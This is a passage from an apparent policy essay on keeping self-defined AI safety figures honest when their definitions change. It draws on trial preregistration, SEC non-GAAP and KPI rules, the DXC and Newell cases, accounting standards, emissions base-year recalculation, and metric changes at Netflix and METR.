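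COMPare covered six weeks at five journals. A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined 70 articles that checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and found no sign that the share changed with the year of publication. Many of the articles did not record whether researchers disclosed the changes, so the share of undisclosed ones is unknown. The review also can't show whether registered trials are reported more honestly than unregistered ones, because an unregistered trial has no earlier plan to compare with its report. Vaccaro points to research in which preregistered studies tended to find smaller effects and more null results. This could be because registration reduces selective reporting, but researchers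 who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials on digestive and liver diseases, found that the most common discrepancy was a change in when the trial researchers assessed the outcome. Readers of AI safety figures would recognize the equivalent, which is changing a figure's time window.

Registration made all of this detectable, but most reviewers didn't check it. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial for a journal, and only a third had looked at the trial's registration. Giving reviewers the registration information may not be enough, since the 2023 review mentions a later trial in which journals did so and discrepancies did not fall. Assigning someone specifically to check for discrepancies looks more promising.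 In *Discrepancy review* (2022), two journals used reviewers whose only task was to compare manuscripts with their registrations. Across 21 manuscripts, authors addressed most of these reviewers' comments. This was a feasibility study without a control group, so it doesn't show how much the reviewers improved the papers.

AI companies would need a similar arrangement. The trials in COMPare had about 14 planned outcomes each, so at the same speed a system card with fifty registered figures would take between 4 and 26 hours to check. That is little work for each new model, but the person who does it must be able to publish the findings without the company's permission. Otherwise a company could block corrections, as two of the journals did.

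### Registration and disclosure in AI safety

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues did not require it. One of the exceptions shows how preregistration protects a result that a developer or a critic might prefer to present differently.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which was not a significant difference. They later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about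 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group also did significantly better at growing cells, with a success rate of 80% against 63%. Someone could have led with this result or the pooled estimate to argue that AI is dangerous, or left both out to argue that it is safe. Because the researchers registered the primary outcome and labeled the pooled estimate as post hoc, readers can see all three results and know which was the main test.

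*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require the materials behind any claim that an advanced model is safe enough or below a threshold. This would make safety claims easier to check after the fact. The paper lists five types of claim, with invented examples.

| Claim | Materials needed to check it | What is typically missing |
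|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring guide | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| A training method cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored outputs in training, test pipeline, original model | The scoring model and the test pipeline |
| Outside testers found no weapons uplift above the threshold | Protocol, threshold and reason for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
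| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, the model's written principles, scoring guide, model version | Jailbreak prompts and scoring guide |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, independent access, outside testers |

The right-hand column lists typical gaps but not how often they occur. Authors would publish the materials by default. If that were too dangerous, a confidential panel would examine them, much as medical ethics boards review patient data without releasing it. If authors couldn't show the materials even to a panel, they could mention the claim as background but not use it as evidence that a model is below a threshold. The proposal would begin with five questions on the conference's author checklist. The panel would start in the second year and review at most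 five papers per cycle.

This rule would be an improvement, but a developer could still choose its definition after seeing the results and then supply complete materials for that definition. The rule would also cover only conference papers, while most safety figures appear in system cards and risk reports. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses the timing by proposing that developers register the categories of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether a test's developers registered its design even earlier, before they built the test.

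### Training to a published test

The main objection to this openness is that a published test soon stops working. If the exact prompts are online, a developer can train a model on them, accidentally or deliberately. The model then scores better on those prompts without becoming safer on others. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because no major developer adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues.

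This is a good reason to hold back the prompts, but not the rest of the specification. Knowing that the company counts users instead of messages, or that its week starts on Monday, doesn't help anyone train a model to score better.

Researchers already hold back test data to check their own claims. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, set aside part of its data, registered thirteen predictions with numerical limits and then scored the reserved data once. Nine held, and readers can see the four that did not. But a developer that keeps its own test secret can still train on it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore recommends that independent bodies keep the held-back tests and control access to them.

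Keeping the prompts secret has drawbacks as well. Unless the tester runs the model on its own computers, the developer's servers receive every prompt, so a test is no longer fully secret after its first use. An independent body with 10,000 prompts could use a fresh 1,000 for each new model and would need to write more after ten models. Each set would also give a slightly different result. If the true failure rate were 2%, a score could easily be off by 0.9 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models would mean little. Outsiders also can't object to bad prompts they can't see. The body could reduce this problem by publishing a few examples at the start, along with a hash of the full set, and releasing the rest once it retires the set.

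Depositing the full specification with an auditor works better for figures that come from private records, such as the share of users in distress. The auditor can see whether the company deposited several versions and can check the published number against the right version, which a hash alone does not allow. But the public has to trust the auditor, which the company usually chooses and pays. A company can reduce that dependence by publishing everything except the parts that someone could misuse. For a misuse detector, the company might publish the whole definition except the cut-off, commit to the cut-off with a hash, and reveal it when the detector is replaced.

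## Reporting a self-defined metric under securities rules

Companies that sell shares to the American public have published self-defined figures for decades, from adjusted profits to subscriber counts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects a company to explain its figure, relate it to the standard one if there is one, and disclose important changes in method. These duties are stricter for financial figures than for operating ones, such as the number of users. The SEC doesn't choose the definitions or ask companies to register them in advance.

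### Adjusted financial figures

Listed companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a common set of rules for figures such as revenue and net income. A non-GAAP measure is one of these figures with items added or removed by the company's own method. For example, a company might report its profit without the cost of a merger because it doesn't expect that cost to recur. Regulation G applies whenever a listed company publishes such a measure, even in a call with analysts. Filings and earnings releases must also meet conditions in Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements.

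Both rules require a reconciliation, a calculation that shows every step between the nearest GAAP figure and the company's own. Suppose a company has net income of $100 million after deducting $20 million in merger costs. If tax is ignored, its reconciliation would show the $20 million being added back to reach an adjusted profit of $120 million. An investor who considers $5 million of those costs ordinary can then subtract that amount to get a stricter figure of $115 million.

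Under Item 10(e), the company must also give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence. The staff interpretations in the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) list ways to fail this test, such as putting the adjusted figure first, printing it in bolder type, or calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP figure just as prominently.

A measure can be misleading even with a reconciliation, and in the staff's view, some are so misleading that no explanation can fix them. A company can mislead by calculating a measure inconsistently, such as by removing a charge this year but not similar charges in earlier years. It then has to disclose and explain the change, and if the change is significant, it may have to recast the earlier figures under the new definition. One-sided adjustments can also mislead, such as removing one-off losses but keeping one-off gains.

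Companies can still change a measure when their business changes. Deloitte's *3.6 Consistency of Non-GAAP Measures* gives the example of a company that begins a two-year restructuring and wants to exclude the cost from its measure. Deloitte advises that management and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) evaluate such a change and that the company disclose it fully.

### Operating figures and the 2020 release

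Regulation G and Item 10(e) don't cover a count of subscribers, because such a count doesn't adjust an accounting figure. In January 2020, the SEC addressed such metrics in release 33-10751 (Federal Register, 2020), which covers key performance indicators, the figures that management uses to judge the business and reports to investors. The release applies to "management's discussion and analysis", the part of a filing in which managers explain the company's results.

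The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric clearly, including how it is calculated, and to explain why it is useful to investors and how management uses it to run or monitor the business. The company should also consider whether readers need to know about any estimates or assumptions behind the metric. In a footnote, the SEC adds that published metrics should not differ materially from those managers use to make decisions. A company that tracks one count internally and publishes a more flattering one would have trouble meeting that expectation.

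If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing four things, to the extent that they are material:

- how the new calculation or presentation differs from the old one
- the reasons for the change
- the effect on the current figures and on those already published
- any other differences in method or results that would help investors understand the company's performance or prospects

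Depending on how significant the change is, the company should also consider recasting earlier figures. Suppose a company reported 100 million daily users last year, including 8 million who only dismissed a notification. This year it stops counting such people and reports 98 million. The published figures show a 2% fall. With last year's figure recast to 92 million, they show 6.5% growth. Recasting helps the company here, but it would be just as necessary if a looser definition alone had made the figure grow.

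Lastly, the company should consider whether it has effective controls over the figure, "to ensure consistency as well as accuracy". Controls are the company's procedures for collecting, checking and approving what it discloses. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify these controls, so a faulty metric can become a problem for them personally.

The release is guidance, and much of it covers only what companies "should consider". To punish a company, the SEC would have to show that the company broke a statute or rule, for example by publishing a misleading figure. SEC staff can also apply pressure by letter. JD Supra reproduces an exchange in which the staff asked a company that discussed subscriber numbers and cancellation rates in its earnings calls to cover them in its filings or explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to add them, with figures for earlier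 periods.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC proposed to lighten several disclosure duties in 2026, but the rules on self-defined metrics remained in force. KPMG's *Non-GAAP financial measures* (2026) still lists Regulation G among the main rules, and the SEC's staff last updated its interpretations in December 2022. The chief accountant of the division that reviews filings told a conference in December 2025 that non-GAAP measures were still a concern, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Officials*. EY (2025) found that the staff sent fewer comment letters in the year to June 2025, but non-GAAP measures remained one of the two most frequent topics.

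The broadest change could come from a review of Regulation S-K, which contains both Item 10(e) and the requirement for management's discussion. The SEC asked for comments in January 2026. JD Supra's *Capital Markets Update* (2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins believes the regulation doesn't always reflect what a reasonable investor would consider important. A proposal from May would let companies report every six months instead of every three, so investors might wait longer to see a new definition in a periodic report. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) describes the rest of the framework as unchanged. The proposal of 13 November concerns executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in effect.

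Meanwhile, traders are about to gain a direct interest in how companies define their metrics. *Six Things to Know About Cboe's Binary KPI Options* (Hunter, 2026) reports that on 13 October the SEC approved binary options on specific metrics at 23 companies. A binary option pays a fixed amount if a stated condition is true and nothing otherwise. Investment Executive's *Exchange aims to rival prediction markets* lists Meta's daily users among the metrics in the proposal from Cboe, the exchange that lists the options. The options settle on the value that the company itself reports to the SEC (Cboe, 2026). If an option pays out above 100 million users, and a new definition moves a company's count from 99 million to 101 million, the change in definition alters who gets paid unless the contract adjusts for it.

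### DXC Technology

DXC, an information technology company formed by a merger in April 2017, published an adjusted profit that excluded "transaction, separation and integration-related" costs. DXC described these as the costs of integration planning, financing and advisory fees for the merger and other acquisitions, and the costs of separating one of its businesses. It told investors that its adjusted measures would help them compare its core operations from one period to the next.

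The SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023) sets out how DXC kept the same description for two years while excluding costs that went well beyond it. DXC excluded more than $38 million over six quarters for moving a data center. Before the merger, the landlord had already refused to renew the lease, so the company would have had to move anyway. DXC also excluded part of a legal settlement with a former executive and the cost of complying with a new accounting standard.

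DXC had no policy for deciding which costs qualified, though its accounting staff had circulated several drafts. Business units proposed costs to a financial planning team and had a reason to propose many, because each approved cost raised the unit's reported profit. The planning team often kept no record of why it approved a cost. Some planners thought the accounting team was responsible for checking whether costs belonged in the public figure, while the accounting team thought the planners had checked more thoroughly than they had. Each quarter, the accounting team had little time to review a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines. An assistant controller repeatedly questioned tens of millions of dollars in costs and asked for evidence, but DXC published the figures without providing it.

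The SEC found that the errors materially inflated adjusted profit in three quarters.

| Quarter of DXC's fiscal year | Published adjusted profit | Minimum overstatement | Overstatement as a share of the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2019 | $573 million | $29 million | 5.3% |
| Fourth, 2019 | $589 million | $30 million | 5.4% |
| First, 2020 | $472 million | $24 million | 5.4% |

Readers could not have spotted the error from the trend, because the minimum error was about the same size each quarter. Between the first two of these quarters, the published and corrected figures both grew by 2.8%.

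DXC paid an $8 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to write a policy, have trained accounting staff approve and document each adjustment, and periodically check its practice against its public description. The SEC accused DXC of negligence, not deliberate deception, and two of the provisions it used require only negligence. The case is a close financial parallel to definitional drift because employees applied a definition more and more loosely, or had never applied it strictly, and no one checked the costs against it.

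### Newell Brands

Newell, the maker of Rubbermaid containers and Elmer's glue, reported growth in "core sales" in the headlines of its earnings releases. Core sales were net sales without the effects of acquisitions, divestitures and currency movements. Newell said the measure showed "sales on a consistent basis" and gave investors a fuller picture of underlying trends.

From the third quarter of 2016 to the second quarter of 2017, Newell's sales fell short of its targets. The SEC's order, which Cooley PubCo (2023) quotes at length, describes several ways Newell raised the measure.

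- It persuaded customers to accept deliveries early, which moved sales from later quarters into the current one.
- It stopped deducting some payments to customers, such as freight allowances, from sales and recorded them as costs.
- It reduced the amounts it had set aside for customer discounts and rebates.
- In one quarter it had third parties collect and store goods until the customers wanted them, and counted the goods as sold.

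Only the second method changed what the measure counted. In a simplified example, a company sells $1,000 million of goods and gives customers $50 million in allowances each year for two years, so its net sales are $950 million each year. If it instead records $20 million of the second year's allowances as a cost, that year's net sales become $970 million. Sales appear to grow by 2.1%, although customers paid the same and profit is unchanged. If the company also recast the first year to $970 million, growth would be zero. Newell did not adjust the earlier year.

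Some of the later reclassifications violated GAAP, so the standard figure was wrong too. Newell's auditor objected to the improper reclassification and the missing adjustment, and a member of the audit committee was concerned about the earlier year. Newell still announced "a solid set of results" for that quarter, although its actual core sales growth was close to zero.

After learning that one quarter would be a "massive" miss, former chief executive Michael Polk gave an instruction to "scrub" the amounts set aside for future costs, according to the SEC (2023). Newell paid $12.5 million and Polk paid $110,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2025) directs the money to people who bought Newell shares between October 2016 and November 2017 and lost money on them.

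A precise definition would have stopped the reclassifications but not the early deliveries, which were real sales under any definition. An AI company could similarly lower its incident count for a quarter, without changing what counts as an incident, by postponing its review of user reports until the quarter had ended. This is why the release calls for disclosure of differences in results as well as in method, and why auditors look at what happens just before and after a period ends.

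### OpenAI's two revenue figures

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion, but in October the figure was $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) identifies the higher figure as annualized revenue for September. Annualized revenue projects revenue from a short period over a whole year, so if OpenAI used a single month, its revenue for that month was either $5.8 billion or $4.2 billion.

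*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the difference lay in how the companies record sales through partners such as cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record only its own $80. Either way, $80 remains to cover other costs. Both methods can comply with GAAP, because the right one depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

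The choice still affects the ratios that investors use. If the developer's final profit on the sale is $8, its profit margin is 8% under Anthropic's method and 10% under OpenAI's. A new contract that gave OpenAI control of the customer relationship could also increase its reported revenue without any additional sales.

OpenAI had shared the $70 billion figure with investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic. As a reconciliation, the calculation might look like this:

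| Step | Annualized amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue under OpenAI's usual method | $50 billion |
| Add the share of sales that partners keep | $20 billion |
| Revenue under Anthropic's method | $70 billion |

An outsider can use this table to test the explanation. If partners kept 20% of each sale, as in the example, they would need $100 billion in sales to keep $20 billion, but the total is only $70 billion. Their real share must therefore be larger. The next table shows what different shares would imply if partner sales account for the whole gap.

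| Average share that partners keep | Customers' payments through these partners | All other OpenAI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $25 billion | $45 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 30% | $67 billion | $3 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | Impossible |

Partners must keep at least 29% on average, and considerably more if OpenAI makes most of its sales directly. Mills does not give the actual share. A full reconciliation would include that share and start from the revenue OpenAI recorded in the month or quarter used for the projection.

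A listed company would have had difficulty publishing the $70 billion figure, because the SEC staff's examples of potentially misleading measures include revenue that counts the full sale when GAAP requires only the seller's share. OpenAI was privately held, so Regulation G did not apply to it, although the general ban on misleading people to sell them securities also covers private companies. It was reasonable for investors to want the comparison, but both figures were called "annualized revenue", and most readers of the September reports could not tell which method had produced the number.

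### Applying the rules to safety figures

Some of these rules would work well for safety figures. Equal prominence would stop a developer from highlighting its prompt injection rate with safeguards and putting the rate without them in an appendix. The objection to one-sided adjustments would apply to a company that removes false alarms from its count of users in distress but doesn't estimate how many people its classifier missed, because it has corrected only the errors that made its figure look worse.

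The SEC's four questions about a changed method are a useful test of existing disclosures. Anthropic rescored Sonnet 4.6 on suicide and self-harm, and the result was 24 points lower. Anthropic disclosed the effect of the change fairly well, because the rescoring amounts to a partial recast. It explained poorly how the method had changed and why, mentioning only "routine evaluation updates".

Reconciliation is harder to apply to safety figures, because there is no standard figure to reconcile them with. A company could instead start from its raw count and show each exclusion. The table illustrates this for the distress rate, using invented figures and a sample of one million accounts each quarter.

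| Step | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that the classifier flags | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Exclude fiction | −450 | −750 |
| Exclude past attempts and concern for others | −200 | −200 |
| Exclude test accounts | −50 | −50 |
| Published count | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Published rate | 0.150% | 0.120% |

The published rate falls by a fifth, and the entire fall comes from the exclusion for fiction. More users may have been writing novels, or reviewers may have started to interpret "fiction" more broadly, much as DXC's staff did with merger costs. Readers can't tell from the table which explanation is right, but they know to ask about the fiction exclusion.

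The raw count is still a weaker starting point than a GAAP figure, because the company also chooses the classifier that produces it. DXC's assistant controller noted that the disputed adjustments would not affect the GAAP numbers. Investors who distrusted the adjusted profit could therefore rely on net income, but readers of a distress rate have no equivalent figure.

A bigger limitation is that securities law exists to protect investors, and its duties generally depend on materiality. The 2020 release uses the Supreme Court's 1976 standard, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to vote or invest. Importance to users is not part of that standard. If a new definition removed 100,000 people in distress from a company's weekly count, the change would matter greatly to anyone planning mental health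 services, but it might not matter to investors unless it affected lawsuits, regulation or sales. The Newell fund likewise compensates shareholders, and a similar fund for a misleading safety figure would pay only investors, even if the company had misled users too.

Safety figures can nevertheless be material. The examples in the 2020 release include the number of data breaches and of account holders affected, so the SEC clearly had some counts of harm in mind. Materiality is easiest to argue when a safety result has direct commercial consequences. Crossing a threshold that obliges a developer to delay its next model could affect a year's revenue, while a half-point change in a refusal rate probably wouldn't. A developer will also find it harder to argue that its safety figures are unimportant to investors if it has told them that customers choose it because its models are safe.

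### What changes when a developer is listed

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026. Before the listing, it had reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, but Mills notes that those figures excluded the cost of paying employees in shares. If Anthropic now publishes a profit that excludes this cost, it has to reconcile that profit to the GAAP figure. Its annual and quarterly reports are also subject to the rules that the SEC applied to DXC, including the requirement for controls. Those controls need to cover any safety figure that is material to investors.

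Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors who buy shares sue a company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, without showing that the company was dishonest or even careless. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October for its public offering. Opinions in such a document can also create liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. If a developer wrote in its registration statement that it believed it had not crossed a threshold, but left out an internal estimate just below that threshold, investors could argue that the omission misled them.

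Anthropic's offering documents included at least one safety measure, its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Federal law shields many forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings, so Anthropic had a strong reason to word the statement carefully. The threshold is defined in a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, as it did in July. If it rewrote the policy again, a later filing that reported whether the threshold had been met would need to identify the version used, or investors could not compare the two statements.

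Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware law also requires the company to report to shareholders on its progress toward that purpose at least every two years, using standards that the board chooses. Those standards are also self-defined metrics, and safety figures would be obvious candidates. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so users cannot.

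Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't easily use their votes to demand better metrics. A company controlled by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Investors are therefore more likely to apply pressure through lawsuits, questions to management or the share price.

The risk of lawsuits could also discourage disclosure. Developers publish many of their safety figures voluntarily, and each one that investors rely on could expose them to liability. A listed developer could respond by dropping its least flattering figures. The 2020 release covers changes in how a company calculates a metric but has no separate instructions for a company that stops publishing one, and securities law would require the dropped figures only if their absence were material to investors.

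## Changing a definition without breaking the series

A developer could prevent definitional drift by never changing a definition, but the figure would eventually stop being useful. METR has run into this problem with its best-known figure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks near the model's limit. In May, METR warned on its latest-results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

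Near that limit, the figure can even fall when a model's results improve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how a researcher altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates, and a few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it toward longer tasks.

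In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". Its update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. A program can't check work like that, so changing the tasks also meant changing how METR measured performance.

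One good reason to change a definition is that a test has become saturated, meaning the best models nearly always pass it. Another is that the test is flawed. METR has dropped or rewritten tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. People may also start using a product differently. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. Lastly, a new kind of harm may appear. A rate of harmful replies, for example, doesn't cover an AI agent that deletes a user's files.

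### Fixing the rule for changes

Keeping a definition unchanged can keep a bad metric in use, and a company may be happy with that. If every new model scores 99.9% on an old test, the company can publish that score for years without changing the definition.

A company should set the rule for changing a definition in advance. The metric specification can state that the company will replace a test once two models in a row score above 99%, or replace a classifier if it catches fewer than 75% of real cases in its yearly check. The company then has less freedom to time a change for a quarter when the new definition would improve its figures. No list of triggers will cover every new harm or product, so the company still needs some discretion. But the rule can also state how the company will handle any change, including one nobody foresaw, and how it will treat figures already published.

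### Policies, estimates and errors

Accountants have long had rules for keeping figures comparable when methods change. The international standard, IAS 8, and its American counterpart, ASC 250, distinguish between a change of policy, a change of estimate and an error. A policy is a method a company chooses, such as how it values its inventory. An estimate is a judgment it makes in applying a method, such as how long a machine will last. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, a company generally applies a new policy to earlier periods as well, but applies a new estimate only from the period of the change onward. An error comes from overlooking or misusing reliable information that was available at the time, and a company corrects material errors by restating the earlier figures.

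| Type of change | Example from accounting | Example from a distress rate | Best treatment of earlier distress rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A new way to value stock | Counting conversations instead of users | Recast |
| Estimate | A machine will last 7 years, not 10 | The classifier catches 75% of real cases, not 80% | Recast if possible |
| Error | The company recorded a sale twice | The company counted test accounts that its definition excludes | Restate |

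The treatment of estimates is the one part that doesn't carry over well. Suppose a company buys a machine for $100 million, expects it to last ten years and records a cost of $10 million a year. After five years, it learns that the machine will last only two more. It leaves the figures for the first five years unchanged and spreads the remaining $50 million over the next two, at $25 million a year. The total is still $100 million, so the higher costs in the last two years make up for the costs that were too low in the first five.

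When a company revises its estimate of how many distress cases its classifier misses, it should usually recast earlier quarters too. Suppose it publishes a distress rate of 0.15%, corrected for missed cases, and new labels show that the classifier catches 75% of real cases instead of 80%. Ignoring false alarms, the corrected rate should have been 0.16%. If the company applies the new estimate only to future quarters, distress will appear to rise by 7% even if the true rate stays the same. The earlier quarters should keep the old estimate only if the classifier really did get worse, perhaps because a new default model changed how people write.

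If a company can't easily tell whether it has changed an accounting policy or an estimate, IAS 8 treats the change as a change of estimate. Safety figures need the opposite default, because calling a change an "estimate" would let a developer avoid restating its old figures.

IAS Plus' *IAS 8 — Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors* explains that if a company can't work out the total effect of a new accounting policy on earlier periods, it applies the policy from the earliest date it practicably can. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps conversations for a year could recalculate its figures for the last four quarters under the new definition and mark a break in the chart before them.

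### How large a change has to be

Recasting takes work, so a company needs to decide which changes are too small to justify it. Companies make the same decision when reporting greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard, a widely used set of rules, a company compares its emissions with those of a base year. If it emitted 100,000 tonnes in that year, then sold a factory responsible for 20,000 of them and now emits 78,000, its emissions seem to have fallen by 22%. Removing the factory from the base year lowers that year's total to 80,000 tonnes, so the real cut is 2.5%.

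According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2026), a company must choose a base year with verifiable data, explain the choice and write a policy on when it will recalculate its base-year figures. The policy must state any significance threshold, which is the size below which the company ignores changes. A merger, the sale of a business, a new method or the discovery of an error can trigger a recalculation. An increase in production does not, because the figures are supposed to show that kind of change.

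The company sets its own threshold. A common benchmark is 5% of total emissions, which Greenly's *Navigating GHG emission base year recalculations* attributes to the Science Based Targets initiative, a body that assesses companies' climate targets. But two revisions could each lower a figure by 4%, staying below the threshold, and together lower it by 7.8%. Only a cumulative threshold would catch that. GHG Protocol (2025) polled members of a working group revising the standard, and most favored a single cumulative threshold for all types of change. As of spring 2026, the revision was unfinished, and GHG Protocol (2026) had tentatively scheduled reviews of the changes for as late as November.

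A developer could recast its safety figures once changes in definition have moved them by a cumulative 5%. It should also recast any figure, however small the difference, if the new definition would change whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was just below the factor of 2 at which its policy applies, so a change in method that raised the estimate by only 2% could have brought it to that level.

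### Overlap, recasting and splicing

Suppose a company reported last quarter that 0.40% of its users showed signs of distress. This quarter it stops counting people who are writing fiction and reports 0.30%. It also applies the old definition to this quarter's records and gets 0.42%, which means the rate rose by 5%. A journalist who compared only 0.40% with 0.30% would wrongly report that it had fallen by 25%.

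An overlap period is a quarter with figures under both definitions. It lets readers separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of changes in users' behavior. Here, the change in behavior raised the figure by 0.02 percentage points, and the new definition lowered it by 0.12.

The company also needs an earlier figure to compare with its new 0.30%. If it still has last quarter's conversations, it can recast the rate by applying the new definition to them. Suppose the result is 0.28%. The rate under the new definition has then risen by 7%, from 0.28% to 0.30%. This is larger than the 5% increase under the old definition because novelists made up 0.12% of users in both quarters, so the entire increase came from the users the company still counts.

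If the company has deleted last quarter's conversations, it can only splice the two series, which means scaling the old figure by the ratio between the definitions in the overlap period:

Spliced rate = 0.40% × (0.30 / 0.42) = 0.286%, or about 0.29%

| Comparison | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition, then new | 0.40% | 0.30% | −25% |
| Old definition in both quarters | 0.40% | 0.42% | +5% |
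| New definition, recast | 0.28% | 0.30% | +7% |
| New definition, spliced | 0.286% | 0.30% | +5% |

Splicing is weaker because it assumes that the new definition would have kept about 71% of flagged users last quarter, the same share as this quarter. If novelists had made up only 0.08% of users then, last quarter's rate under the new definition would have been 0.32%, and distress would have fallen by 6%. The splice would still show a 5% rise, because it copies the trend from the old definition and adds no information about the earlier quarter.

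A longer overlap shows whether the assumption is reasonable. If the ratio stays between 0.70 and 0.72 for four quarters, the spliced figure is probably close. If it varies between 0.65 and 0.80, last quarter's rate could have been anything from 0.26% to 0.32%, and the company can't tell whether distress rose or fell. Errors also compound with each splice. If three successive splices each use a ratio that is 10% too high, the oldest figures end up 33% too high. A chart should therefore mark spliced figures differently from recast ones.

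### Netflix's changing count of viewers

In January 2020 Netflix changed how it counted the households that watched a title. Until then, a household had to watch 70% of a film or of one episode of a series. Under the new rule, two minutes were enough. Netflix explained that its titles had come to vary widely in length. Under the old rule, a viewer had to watch about 10 minutes of a 15-minute episode but 92 minutes of a 132-minute film.

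Netflix also disclosed that the new metric was about 35% higher on average, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020). The documentary series *Our Planet*, for example, had 45 million households under the new rule and 33 million under the old one. In MediaPost's *Netflix Adds 8.8M Subscribers In Q4, Intros New Viewership Reporting Method*, Netflix compares its method to YouTube's view counts and to *The New York Times*'s lists of most popular articles, which count readers who only opened an article.

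When Netflix changed its definition, it gave a reason, the average effect and one title's figures under both definitions, but outsiders can't use the average to convert other titles' figures. Dividing the new figure by 1.35 gives the correct 33 million for *Our Planet*. For a hypothetical film that 30 million households start and 10 million finish, it gives 22 million, more than twice the correct number.

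Two minutes is also a low threshold. Fortune (2019) called it "dubious" because Netflix promotes its own titles heavily and starts many of them automatically. Netflix had already used the two-minute rule for its rankings of the most popular titles of 2019, while its usual count still required 70%, so for a few weeks it used two definitions of watching at once.

Netflix has since changed its main measure twice more. It switched to hours viewed in 2021 and to "views", the hours viewed divided by the title's running time, in 2023. If 60 households each watch two minutes of a two-hour film, the film gets no views under the 70% rule, 60 under the two-minute rule and one under the 2023 rule.

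### METR's revision of the time horizon

METR published much more about its own change of method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes how METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated another 53 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, and moved its tests to different software.

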